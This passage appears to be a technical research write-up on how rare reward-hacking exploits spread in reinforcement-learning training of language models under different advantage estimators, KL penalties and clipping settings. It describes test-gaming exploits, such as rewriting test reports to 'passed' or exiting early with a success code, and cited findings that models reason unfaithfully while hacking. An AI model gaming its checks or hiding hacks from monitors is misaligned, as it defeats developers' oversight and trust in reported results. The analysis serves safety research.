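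The words also differed in more than rarity. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequencies of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20, and the model's stories became less like fairy tales and more like adventures. "Tuesday" may have taken longer partly because so much else had to change.

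### Variance at takeoff

In separate runs with the word "silver", Prime Intellect tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group. At first, both the word's frequency and the variance stayed near zero. The frequency then climbed to about 50% over roughly twenty steps while the variance rose steeply. Once the frequency passed 50% for good, a point the researchers call liftoff, the variance fell back towards zero. In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of rollouts.

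Most of this follows from arithmetic, because the variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 50%, the value that defines liftoff. The observed peak also indicates that individual groups were mixed, so the word was spreading across the prompts together. If half of the groups had used the word every time and the other half never had, the overall frequency would still have been 50%, but the variance within groups would have been zero.

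The peak in variance comes too late to serve as a warning, because about half of the rollouts already contain the exploit by then. The earlier rise in variance is more useful, although if the keyword is known, counting it directly gives the same information.

### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have "no rarity floor" and that rare ones are slow but not impossible to learn. The two-behaviour model supports this in principle. A group in which every rollout fails leaves the exploit's logit unchanged, and any group with both an exploit and a failure raises it. Since no update lowers the logit, an exploit with any positive starting probability eventually takes over.

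The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its rarest word, "Tuesday", started in about one story in 640, and the only listed run for that word ended just short of 50%. A run of 100 steps contains 12,800 rollouts, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about twenty times even without any learning. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear at least once in only 1.3% of such runs, and under the centred law its takeoff would last about 1,500 times as long. The length of a run therefore sets a practical minimum for how probable a behaviour must be at the start for training to amplify it, and this minimum falls as developers train on more rollouts.

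The keyword was also an easy exploit to reinforce because it is a single word that any story can include, and the open-ended prompt set no other requirements that could compete for reward. In the company's other experiments, the hack was delayed when the model could still improve on the main task. There is good evidence that a starting rate of a few in a thousand offers little protection when nothing competes with the exploit. It is only weak evidence about exploits that take many coordinated steps or begin at a rate of one in a million.

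### What the two-behaviour model leaves out

The growth laws assume that the optimizer applies each gradient at its natural size. AdamW rescales gradients, so a small but consistent one can move the parameters almost as far as a large one. If the exploit were the only source of gradient and the rescaling were perfect, the logit would rise at a constant rate and takeoff time would be ln u. Scaled to the 11 steps for "forgotten", this predicts 18 or 19 steps for "midnight", close to the observed 18. The prediction for "Tuesday", 29 steps, is too low, possibly because the rarest words contribute no gradient at most early steps, but nobody has tested this explanation on the keyword runs.

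Limits on the size of updates can also slow growth. The current default in Prime Intellect's software ignores any token whose probability has changed by more than a set amount since the model sampled it. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled in probability but risen by only 0.1 percentage points, so this kind of limit does little to restrain an exploit early on. The software also generates each step's rollouts while it is still training on the previous step's, so an increase in the exploit's probability takes at least one extra step to affect the data.

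The largest omission is that, in real training, all problems share one set of parameters. An update on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others, and genuine solutions compete with exploits for reward. Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, includes both effects. It tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each problem, and estimates from real training runs how outcomes on one problem change these probabilities on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen settings, with an average error of 11.3%.

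They also found that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take considerably longer to reach the onset than one that hardly hacks at first. Under all three growth laws, however, a higher starting rate always means an earlier takeoff when the learning rate is the same.

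## The same rare exploit under different advantage estimators

GRPO's formula is one of several rules, called advantage estimators, that developers use to turn a group's rewards into advantages. These rules assign very different advantages to a lone success. We can compare them using the earlier group of sixteen, in which one exploit earns 1 and fifteen honest attempts earn 0.

### One group, six rules

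GRPO, as before, gives the exploit 3.75 and each failure −0.25. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The exploit then has the centred advantage of 0.94, and each failure has −0.06. (Dr. GRPO also changes how answers of different lengths count, which makes no difference here.)

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the mean of the other fifteen. None of the others passed, so the exploit gets 1 − 0 = 1.00. Each failure is compared with fourteen failures and one pass, so it gets −0.07. These are the centred values multiplied by 16/15, as Bay and Yearick's identity requires. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to this kind of training, says to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind" from GRPO. That is right about the baseline, but RLOO as usually defined also omits the division by the standard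 deviation, which matters far more for a lone success than the choice of mean.

MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides the result by that mean. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.9375/0.0625 = 15. A failure's advantage is −1 in any group with mixed results, because its reward is 0.

PPO computes the advantage by subtracting a critic's predicted reward from the actual reward. The model almost always fails this problem, so an accurate critic predicts a reward close to 0. The exploit therefore gets an advantage of about 1.00, and the failures get about 0.

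*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes normalizing over the whole batch. Its version for complex tasks subtracts the group mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards across the batch. The exploit's advantage therefore depends on the rewards for the other problems. Suppose a batch has sixteen problems, and half of the rollouts pass on each of the other fifteen. Those 240 rollouts each lie 0.5 from their group's mean, so the standard deviation of the batch is about 0.49. The exploit, as the only pass in its group of sixteen, lies 0.94 above its group's mean, so its advantage is 0.94/0.49, or 1.92. If no other rollout in the batch passes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 and the exploit's advantage rises to 15.5.

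| Estimator | Lone exploit | Each failure beside it | A pass in a half-solved group | Exploit relative to that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| Centred (Dr. GRPO) | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Accurate critic (PPO) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Division by group mean (MaxRL) | 15 | −1 | 1 | 15 |
| Batch normalization, other groups half solved | 1.92 | −0.13 | 1.02 | 1.9 |
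| Batch normalization, no other success | 15.5 | −1.03 | none in batch | – |

### Why the raw size misleads

The advantages in the lone-exploit column don't directly show how strongly each estimator reinforces an exploit. The advantage under MaxRL is four times that under GRPO and sixteen times that under Dr. GRPO, but multiplying every advantage by four has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by four, and developers tune the learning rate for the estimator they use. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) points out that with Adam-family optimizers, a uniform change of scale has no effect even without such tuning.

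A common scale therefore cancels, leaving only the exploit's weight relative to everything else the model is learning from. The last column of the table compares this weight with that of a pass in a half-solved group. Centring alone gives the lone exploit 1.9 times the weight, because it lies 15/16 above its group's mean, while the other pass lies only 1/2 above its own. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles this ratio, since the standard deviation of a half-solved group is about twice that of a group with one pass. Dividing by the mean instead multiplies the 1.9 by eight, because the two means are 1/2 and 1/16.

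The half-solved group has eight passes, however, so as a whole it outweighs the group with a single exploit under GRPO and RLOO, but not under MaxRL. GRPO's multiplier on the contrast between passing and failing rollouts falls from 0.50 for the half-solved group to 0.24 for the group with a single pass, as before. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that RLOO's multiplier is the square of GRPO's, so it falls further, from 0.25 to 0.06. MaxRL's multiplier is 1 − q, where q is the share of the group that passes, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.94.

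In the earlier example batch, which had nine half-solved groups and one lone exploit, the exploit received 5.1% of the positive advantage under GRPO. Its share would be 2.5% under the centred rule, RLOO, or batch normalization with a group baseline, and 17.2% under MaxRL. If the exploit were the only pass in the batch, its share would be 100% under every rule, and only the absolute size of the update could differ.

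### When the rest of the batch fails

The absolute size of the gradient still matters when it changes from step to step. Adam adjusts only to the average size of recent gradients, so a gradient much larger than those before it moves the model further.

Batch normalization can produce such jumps because it makes the squared advantages add up to the number of rollouts in the batch, here 256, as long as at least one group has mixed results. If half the rollouts in each of the other fifteen groups succeed, those groups account for nearly all of that total. If every other rollout fails, the exploit's group accounts for all of it, and the exploit's advantage is eight times as large. In both batches, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 3.75 and the centred rule gives it 0.94.

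On a problem set so hard that only exploits pass, most batches contain no success and produce no update. The occasional batch with one exploit produces an update scaled as if the whole batch had been informative. The optimizer eventually compensates for the extra scale if every batch that produces an update is like this, but it cannot fully compensate if these batches alternate with ordinary ones.

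A simpler version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of using a group baseline. With the other fifteen groups half solved, the lone exploit gets an advantage of 1.06, the same as every other pass, even though it is the only pass in its group. Each of the fifteen failures beside it gets −0.95, and even a group in which all sixteen rollouts fail has large negative advantages. These extra contributions to the update cancel on average, since the batch mean hardly depends on any single answer, but they make individual updates noisier. Comparing estimators only by the exploit's advantage is therefore incomplete, because the failures' advantages also shape the update.

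### What MaxRL optimizes

MaxRL's large weight on rare passes is deliberate, because its designers set out to maximize log p instead of p. They write the gradient of log p as a sum:

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers passes. Plain training keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most when passes are rare, because a second or third attempt adds a lot to the chance of success. A finite group can estimate only some of these terms. With G rollouts, the practical version of MaxRL covers the first G − 1.

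MaxRL therefore multiplies the plain policy gradient for a problem with pass probability p by (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹)/p, where G is the group size. At p = 0.1%, this weight is 14.9 with 16 rollouts and about 61 with 64, compared with 1,000 for the exact gradient of log p. MaxRL thus weights rare passes much more heavily in larger groups, and a lone success in a group of 64 has an advantage of 63.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows why a developer might want this. On computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four rollouts per problem beat RLOO with 128. In 1,000-step runs on mathematics with two Qwen3 models, MaxRL kept finding at least one correct answer to a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did. But on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO reached their peak accuracy after about ten passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty.

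None of those experiments used a verifier that was known to be easy to cheat. On a hackable task, the first passing rollout may be an exploit, and MaxRL would then boost it as much as it boosts a rare correct proof. MaxRL is less extreme than GRPO once most rollouts are exploits. When fifteen rollouts exploit the check and one honest attempt fails, GRPO gives the honest attempt an advantage of −3.75, while MaxRL gives it the usual −1.

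### How a critic differs

Unlike a group-based rule, a token-level critic can give tokens in the same rollout different advantages. Developers of reasoning models usually set PPO's two discounting parameters, γ and λ, to 1 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SPPO*). The advantage at each token is then the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point.

Take the program that replaces run_tests(), and suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.02 until the program defines that function and 0.90 afterwards. The program passes and earns 1. Every token up to and including the definition, even in the import lines, gets an advantage of 0.98, and every later token gets 0.10. With λ = 0, the advantage would follow changes in the prediction, so the definition would get 0.88, the final token 0.10, and every other token 0. A critic this accurate would then reinforce the exploit and almost nothing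 else in the program, which no group-based rule can do from a single rollout.

Real critics are less precise. The critic that Wang, Li and colleagues examined distinguished correct reasoning from incorrect only near the end of an answer, a problem they call the tail effect. Ordinary PPO lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 45.0% to 44.1%, while GRPO raised it to 47.1%. These tasks had an answer check, so the results do not show whether a critic would learn to detect something as conspicuous as a replaced test function sooner than it detects a sound argument.

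A critic also learns to predict the reward from an exploit once the exploit is common. If 90% of rollouts exploit a problem, an accurate critic predicts 0.9, so each exploit gets an advantage of only 0.10 and each failure gets −0.90. The group mean has much the same effect, but it adjusts immediately, while a critic takes time to learn. If the hack rate has risen to 50% and the critic still predicts 0.2, each exploit gets an advantage of 0.80 instead of 0.50. This delay makes the updates noisier but doesn't speed up the exploit on average, as long as the prediction depends only on the problem, not the answer.

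A critic can also apply what it learns on one problem to another. If an exploit has received high rewards on many tasks, the critic may predict a high reward on a new task of the same type. Sixteen honest failures on that task would then all have negative advantages, whereas a group-based rule would leave the model unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues rely on this kind of generalization in their SPPO method, which predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone and needs only one rollout per problem. On 200 held-out problems, its predictions rose with the measured success rates.

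PPO implementations often also standardize advantages across the batch. The exploit's advantage of 1.00 then grows or shrinks depending on the rest of the batch, as it does under REINFORCE++.

### The dispute over the standard deviation

Researchers disagree most about dividing by the group's standard deviation. Critics argue that this step biases the update and amplifies noise.

Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate of how far a reward lies above its expected value. Their proof assumes Gaussian rewards, so it does not cover pass/fail rewards, and any rescaled advantage would differ from the raw one anyway. More importantly, the scaling factor depends on the rollout's own reward, so a lone pass helps determine the standard deviation that its centered reward is divided by. For pass/fail rewards, the practical effect is the change of objective described earlier.

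They also warn that if all the rewards in a group are similar, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage "explodes". This overstates the danger, since no advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed 3.75. Their own method has a higher ceiling, about 15.9 for a batch of 256 rollouts. The main problem is that dividing by the standard deviation can give trivial reward differences the same weight as large ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division because their reward models gave slightly different scores to almost every answer, and dividing amplified the noise in those scores.

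A pass/fail verifier has no such noise, but a similar problem appears when a developer adds a small bonus. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied training that adds a secondary reward, such as one for brevity, to the reward for a correct answer. If no answer in a group is correct, only the secondary reward differs between answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes its scale. A behaviour worth 0.1 points then gets the same advantage, 3.75, as a correct answer worth a full point. With centred advantages it would get 0.09. On hard problems, giving a dubious check a low weight therefore limits its effect under the centred rule, but not under GRPO or a rule that divides by the mean.

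In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to noise. They trained agents on multi-turn tasks and sorted the problems by how much the reward varied within each group. Where it varied little, the gradient from the task was weak, while the gradient from penalties such as the KL term stayed the same. To address this, they rank groups by reward variance and update only on the highest-ranked groups that together account for a chosen share of the total variance.

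That filter would affect rare exploits more than the choice between GRPO and RLOO would. In the batch with nine half-solved groups, the lone exploit's group accounts for 2.5% of the variance and ranks last among the mixed groups, so the filter would exclude it at any chosen share up to about 97%. The filter would also exclude a rare genuine solution, but it would keep the exploit if that were the only pass in the batch.

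The experiments that count against dividing by the group standard deviation are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained on only thirty competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. They appear to have used the version of REINFORCE++ without a group baseline, so the two methods differed in more than the division. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to solve arithmetic puzzles with a calculator, and their GRPO run collapsed after about thirty steps. They blame unstable group standard deviations and groups that carry no signal. But their best run used DAPO, which divides by the same standard deviation, and it solved 66.0% of new puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 56.6% for RLOO and 44.8% for GRPO. The GRPO run also limited policy changes far more tightly than the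 DAPO run, so its collapse is weak evidence about the effect of the division.

The main argument for dividing by each group's own standard deviation comes from Ge and colleagues, who interpret the division as a step size adapted to the local curvature of the objective. Their experiments are cleaner because all the rules they compared used the same rollouts, group baseline and optimizer. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, all the rules performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by the standard deviation led plain mean subtraction by about three percentage points on easier problems and seven on harder ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close.

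The rules showed no clear benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. Their final results differed by no more than the normal variation between three repeated runs. Part of the theory assumes that updates for different problems don't interfere with one another. Ge and colleagues found that this was nearly true at the start of training but became increasingly false later.

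The two sides largely agree that the division gives problems with few passes a larger share of the update. This helps if the passes are correct, and the seven-point gain on harder problems is good evidence that it does. On hard problems with a weak verifier, the larger share favours the exploit.

### Evidence from hack rates

No published experiment appears to change only the advantage estimator and measure how quickly a rare exploit spreads. Deng and colleagues measured the onset of reward hacking while varying the model size, number of rollouts, learning rate and order of the problems, but not the estimator.

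Li, Woo and colleagues come closest to comparing the same rare exploit under different advantage estimators. In one of their settings, a model earned half a point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and half a point for a negative answer, right or wrong. Only about 5% of the true answers were negative. Before training, the two Qwen3 models gave negative answers 0.7% and 0.5% of the time. By the end, the rate was at least 99.9% for both models under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But with final rates this close to 100%, we can't tell which method reached them first, and a negative answer is easy to produce on any problem.

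This matches their theory, in which GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient all converge on the behaviour that earns reward most reliably. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a loophole under both RLOO and GRPO. The study tested a method of detecting hacks and did not compare how quickly the model learned the exploit under each estimator.

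Two results suggest that the division makes hacking worse. *GARDO* (2025) trained image generators against an imperfect reward and found that removing the division reduced reward hacking but did not solve it. Li and colleagues, in their work on audits, corrected the update by running a stronger check on a sample of passing programs. With one such correction in Countdown-Code, another hackable environment, hacking was held to 0.82% of rollouts without the division but levelled off at 19.06% with the division. This was a single run, and the division both changed the weight of rare passes and interfered with the correction. A different correction suppressed hacking with or without the division.

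*GDPO* (2026) reports that an uncommon rewarded behaviour spread under GRPO but disappeared in training without the division. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Before training, 4.7% of its outputs had the right format. After training, the share was 76.3% with GRPO and zero without the division, averaged over five runs each. This behaviour was desirable, but training would reinforce an undesirable one in the same way. Because the two rewards were added together, competition between them may explain part of the difference.

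*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) provides a weaker hint. It rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed. This sped up early learning much more under GRPO than under RLOO, possibly because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation amplifies partial passes when full passes are scarce. The final results were almost the same as with pass/fail rewards.

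When a rare exploit competes with half-solved problems, MaxRL gives the exploit the most weight, GRPO gives it less, and the centred, leave-one-out and batch-normalized rules give it the least. This ranking comes from derivation, and the evidence from training is compatible with it but does not establish it.

Testing the effect that the formulas predict would take many runs. Hou compared GRPO with variants including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on a 1-billion-parameter model, and after 80 steps the average accuracies of the four variants were within four percentage points of one another. But that model solved 18% of the problems before training, so successes were not rare. When Hou used a prompt under which the model solved only 0.23%, two GRPO runs that differed only in their random seed finished at 8.9% and 1.3%. Because identical setups differed this much, one or two runs per estimator could not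 reveal an effect of the predicted size.

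## KL penalties, clipping, entropy and other settings that slow or speed an exploit

The estimator determines how strongly an update reinforces an exploit. Some other settings limit how far repeated updates can move the policy, and others change how often the model samples the exploit. Developers usually choose these settings to keep training stable and get high scores on honest tasks, so their effect on exploits is incidental.

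### What a KL penalty can hold back

The KL penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the two-behaviour model, let p be the exploit's current probability, p₀ its probability under the reference model, and Δ the extra reward it earns over a failure. Training then maximizes

pΔ − β[ p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ]

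Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = exp(Δ/β) · p₀/(1 − p₀)

At the optimum, the exploit's odds are therefore its original odds times exp(Δ/β). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives the general form for any number of answers, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

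Suppose an exploit starts at 0.09%, every other response fails, and a pass is worth one point. The initial odds against the exploit are about 1,110 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of 7.01. The exploit stays below 50% only if 1/β is less than 7.01, so β must exceed about 0.14.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | almost 100% |
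| 0.1 | 22,000 | 95% |
| 0.15 | 790 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |

As the KL coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the exploit goes from taking over almost completely to being a minority behaviour. The threshold, about 0.14 here, depends only weakly on how rare the exploit is, falling to 0.07 for one that starts at one in a million. It is proportional to the size of the reward, so a verifier that gives three extra points for a pass rather than one raises it to 0.43, unless the advantage estimator removes the reward's scale.

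The penalty also slows the exploit's approach to the optimum. It has no effect when training starts, because the policy and the reference model are identical, and little effect soon after. As the exploit spreads, the penalty offsets a share of the reward's effect equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which the exploit's odds have grown. With β = 0.02, that share is 10% when the exploit reaches a tenth of rollouts and 14% when it reaches half. With β = 0.1, the shares are 48% and 70%.

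If some rollouts solve the problem honestly, the formula multiplies their odds relative to failure by the same factor as it does for exploits. The optimum therefore keeps the reference model's ratio of genuine solutions to exploits, such as ten to one, at any positive β. This offers little protection when β is small, because the KL penalty then restores the ratio only weakly, and a run may stop long before the penalty has had much effect. It also doesn't help on problems the model can't solve, since there are no genuine solutions to preserve.

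*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) identifies a different limit of KL penalties for learned reward models. If the reward errors have heavy tails, so that huge errors are not very rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. A pass/fail verifier can't make an error larger than one pass, but with β = 0.02 an error of that size is enough for an exploit to take over.

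### Why GRPO weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the centred reward by its standard deviation but does not scale the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this is equivalent to leaving the centred reward unscaled and multiplying the penalty coefficient β by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a pass/fail reward. The effective penalty also shrinks as the policy settles on one behaviour, because the rewards then vary less.

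With exact normalization, the exploit that starts at 0.09% stays below 50% only if β exceeds about 0.29, twice the earlier threshold. If β is below about 0.27, the reward pushes the hack rate up more strongly than the penalty pulls it down, whatever the current rate. A β of 0.2 would hold the exploit to 12% with centred advantages but let it take over completely with exact normalization. Mroueh's fixed points satisfy the same balance between reward and penalty, although the hack rate can overshoot them when it jumps from one round to the next.

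The way GRPO estimates the divergence also affects the gradient. For each sampled answer, GRPO computes the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's, and the penalty is that ratio minus its logarithm minus 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that when the answers come from the current policy, the average penalty equals the intended divergence, but the gradient matches that of the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's answers rather than the policy's.

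GRPO's version of the KL penalty restrains a rare exploit less than the intended penalty would as the exploit spreads. The intended penalty's effect against an exploit grows with the natural logarithm of how many times more common it has become, which is 6.3 for a rise from 0.09% to 50%. In GRPO's version, the corresponding quantity can't exceed 1, however rare the exploit was at first. Vojnovic and Yun prove that for a question with two answers and very large groups, the model ends up giving the rewarded answer at least 1/(1 + β²) of the time. That is 99.8% at β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in TRL, a widely used training library.

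Their stationary conditions, together with the formulas above, give the β needed to keep the same exploit below half.

| Penalty gradient | Centred advantages | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended KL divergence | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| GRPO's estimator | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A published β is therefore hard to interpret without the code. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public libraries, so some runs do not optimize the KL-regularized objective their developers intended. The table also treats an answer as a single choice, but real implementations apply the penalty to each token, so an exploit that needs several unlikely tokens is penalized for each one.

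### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The best open evidence on β comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 post by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They used open models and tools to reproduce an Anthropic study of reward hacking. They trained on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

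Their environment accepts three exploits. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests run, or add a configuration file that rewrites the test report to "passed". A pass earns 4 points, and using the reasoning tags correctly earns 1.

The main experiment used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. The team trained the models with DAPO and added an optional KL penalty. *DAPO* omits this penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The team set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

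All four models learned to hack under most of these values. A separate sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model added β = 0.1 and several ways of describing the exploits. Detailed descriptions in English produced hacking most consistently, and lower β values led to faster hacking. The hacking at most values and the faster hacking at lower ones both fit the calculation, in which every tested β is too small to prevent a takeover but large enough to slow one. These results don't test the threshold itself, because even 0.1 is below the lowest figure in the table. The training code builds on TRL, and the team describes its penalty as similar to GRPO's, so the relevant threshold is probably closer to 1.

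The wording of the prompt also affected how soon the model learned to hack. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and β = 0.02, the team tried six versions of the prompt, including ones that asked the model to hack, allowed hacking or forbade it. The model learned to hack under all six, and did so soonest when the prompt encouraged it.

One 32-billion-parameter Olmo run learned to hack and then lost the behaviour. In another run, on a different set of programming problems called APPS, the model learned to hack, its reward fell to nearly zero, and it later learned to hack again more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation. Under the growth laws, an exploit that earns reward should only become more common, so something outside the two-behaviour model must have caused these collapses.

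### Reasoning that leaves out the hack

The team noticed that a KL penalty changed what the models wrote before they hacked. In two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with similar hack rates, the model trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 far more often reasoned about solving the problem and then submitted an exploit. The team calls this reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match the output.

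In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, that varied only the KL penalty. Across three random seeds, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack with or without the penalty, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5-32B gave unfaithful reasoning in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

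The optimum derived above suggests why, since it keeps the reference model's proportions among answers that earn the same reward. If a model can write an exploit without first discussing it, the exploit earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so only the KL penalty distinguishes the two cases. The penalty favours reasoning that the reference model would be likely to write, which on programming problems is mostly an honest attempt at the algorithm.

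UK AISI favours much the same account, and one of its experiments supports it. Applying the penalty to the final code but not to the reasoning roughly halved the unfaithfulness. Because about half remained, the penalty's effect on reasoning tokens isn't the only cause. Deducting half a point when a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful made the reasoning almost fully faithful, though the researchers worry that optimizing against a judge could have side effects.

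The penalty had these effects even though it contributed only 2–3% of the training loss at β = 0.02. In the two-behaviour model, the pull of GRPO's penalty is similarly small, at 2% of the reward's push when the exploit has reached half of rollouts. A force that small can't stop a rewarded behaviour, but it can shape features of the answer that the reward doesn't affect. For monitoring, a weak KL penalty may be worse than none, because it leaves the hack rate high and removes the most readable sign of hacking. But models with faithful reasoning scored about three times as high on the team's tests of misaligned behaviour, so removing the penalty also has a drawback.

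### How clipping limits a rare token

Clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the rollout, and let A be the rollout's advantage. GRPO and PPO maximize, for each token,

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

where the clip function replaces any r outside the given range with the nearer end of the range. When A is positive, the expression stops growing once r passes 1 + ε_high, so the rollout gives that token no further push. When A is negative, the downward push ends once r falls below 1 − ε_low.

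Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it restricts increases for rare tokens much more than for common ones. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. *DAPO* found that tokens clipped at the upper limit in its runs had an average probability below 0.2.

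In early *DAPO* runs, the model's answers to a problem became nearly identical, a failure called entropy collapse. *DAPO* attributes this to the upper clipping bound, which limits how quickly rare tokens can become more likely. It therefore raised ε_high to 0.28, which lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.0128. It left ε_low at 0.2 because a wider lower range would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. Adding this change to an earlier version of the recipe raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%.

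Raising the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28 also lets a rare exploit grow faster. Suppose an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 0.09%, and that probability grows by the full clipped ratio in every sampling round. The exploit reaches a probability of 50% in 35 rounds with a bound of 0.2 and in 26 rounds with 0.28. If it instead depends on three tokens of about 9.7% each, all three can grow at once, and it needs only 12 and 9 rounds. Clipping applies to each token separately, so it slows an exploit less when the exploit's low probability is spread over several tokens.

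These counts are not strict minimums. Clipping removes the gradient only after a token has crossed the bound, so a large update can overshoot, and updates from other rollouts can push the same token further. Early in training, the exploit's rarity often limits growth more than the bound does, because an exploit that appears in 0.09% of rollouts is absent from most steps of 256 rollouts.

Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no parameter has changed yet and r equals 1 for every token. Even a lone success with an advantage of 3.75 has its full effect on that update. *DAPO* makes sixteen updates per sampling round, so clipping can take effect from the second update on. A run that makes only one update per round never clips, whatever the value of ε. An exception can arise when training samples with a slightly older copy of the model, as Golechha and colleagues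 did to save time. If the code measures r against that copy, r can differ from 1 even on the first update.

According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), a newer variant called CISPO caps the weight on a token outside the clipping range but keeps its gradient. Training would then continue to reinforce a rare exploit token that has crossed the upper bound, whereas ordinary clipping would stop. Another newer variant, TDPO, tightens the upper bound only for tokens that are already likely, so it restricts a rare exploit no more than ordinary clipping does.

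### Entropy before and after takeover

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For one choice it is −Σ π ln π, where π is each token's probability. It is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.008 if one of them has 99.9% probability. An exploit at 0.09% adds less than 0.01 to the entropy of the choice that leads to it, so you can't tell from a plot of average entropy whether a rare exploit is present.

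*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how clipping changes entropy. In a pretrained model, a few likely tokens hold most of the probability, and the tokens that clipping affects tend to be rarer than average. Clipping from above lowers entropy because it removes updates that would make those tokens more likely, while clipping from below raises entropy by removing updates that would make them less likely.

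To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues analysed random rewards, which are unrelated to the answer, and found that clipping alone still changes entropy. A developer can preserve entropy by raising ε_high, as *DAPO* did, or by lowering ε_low, which clips more of the updates that reduce a token's probability. Park and colleagues confirmed on mathematics problems that both settings control entropy and that keeping it higher improves the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that a higher upper bound reduces the loss of entropy in models that have already had alignment training, but notes that developers have little guidance on the best value.

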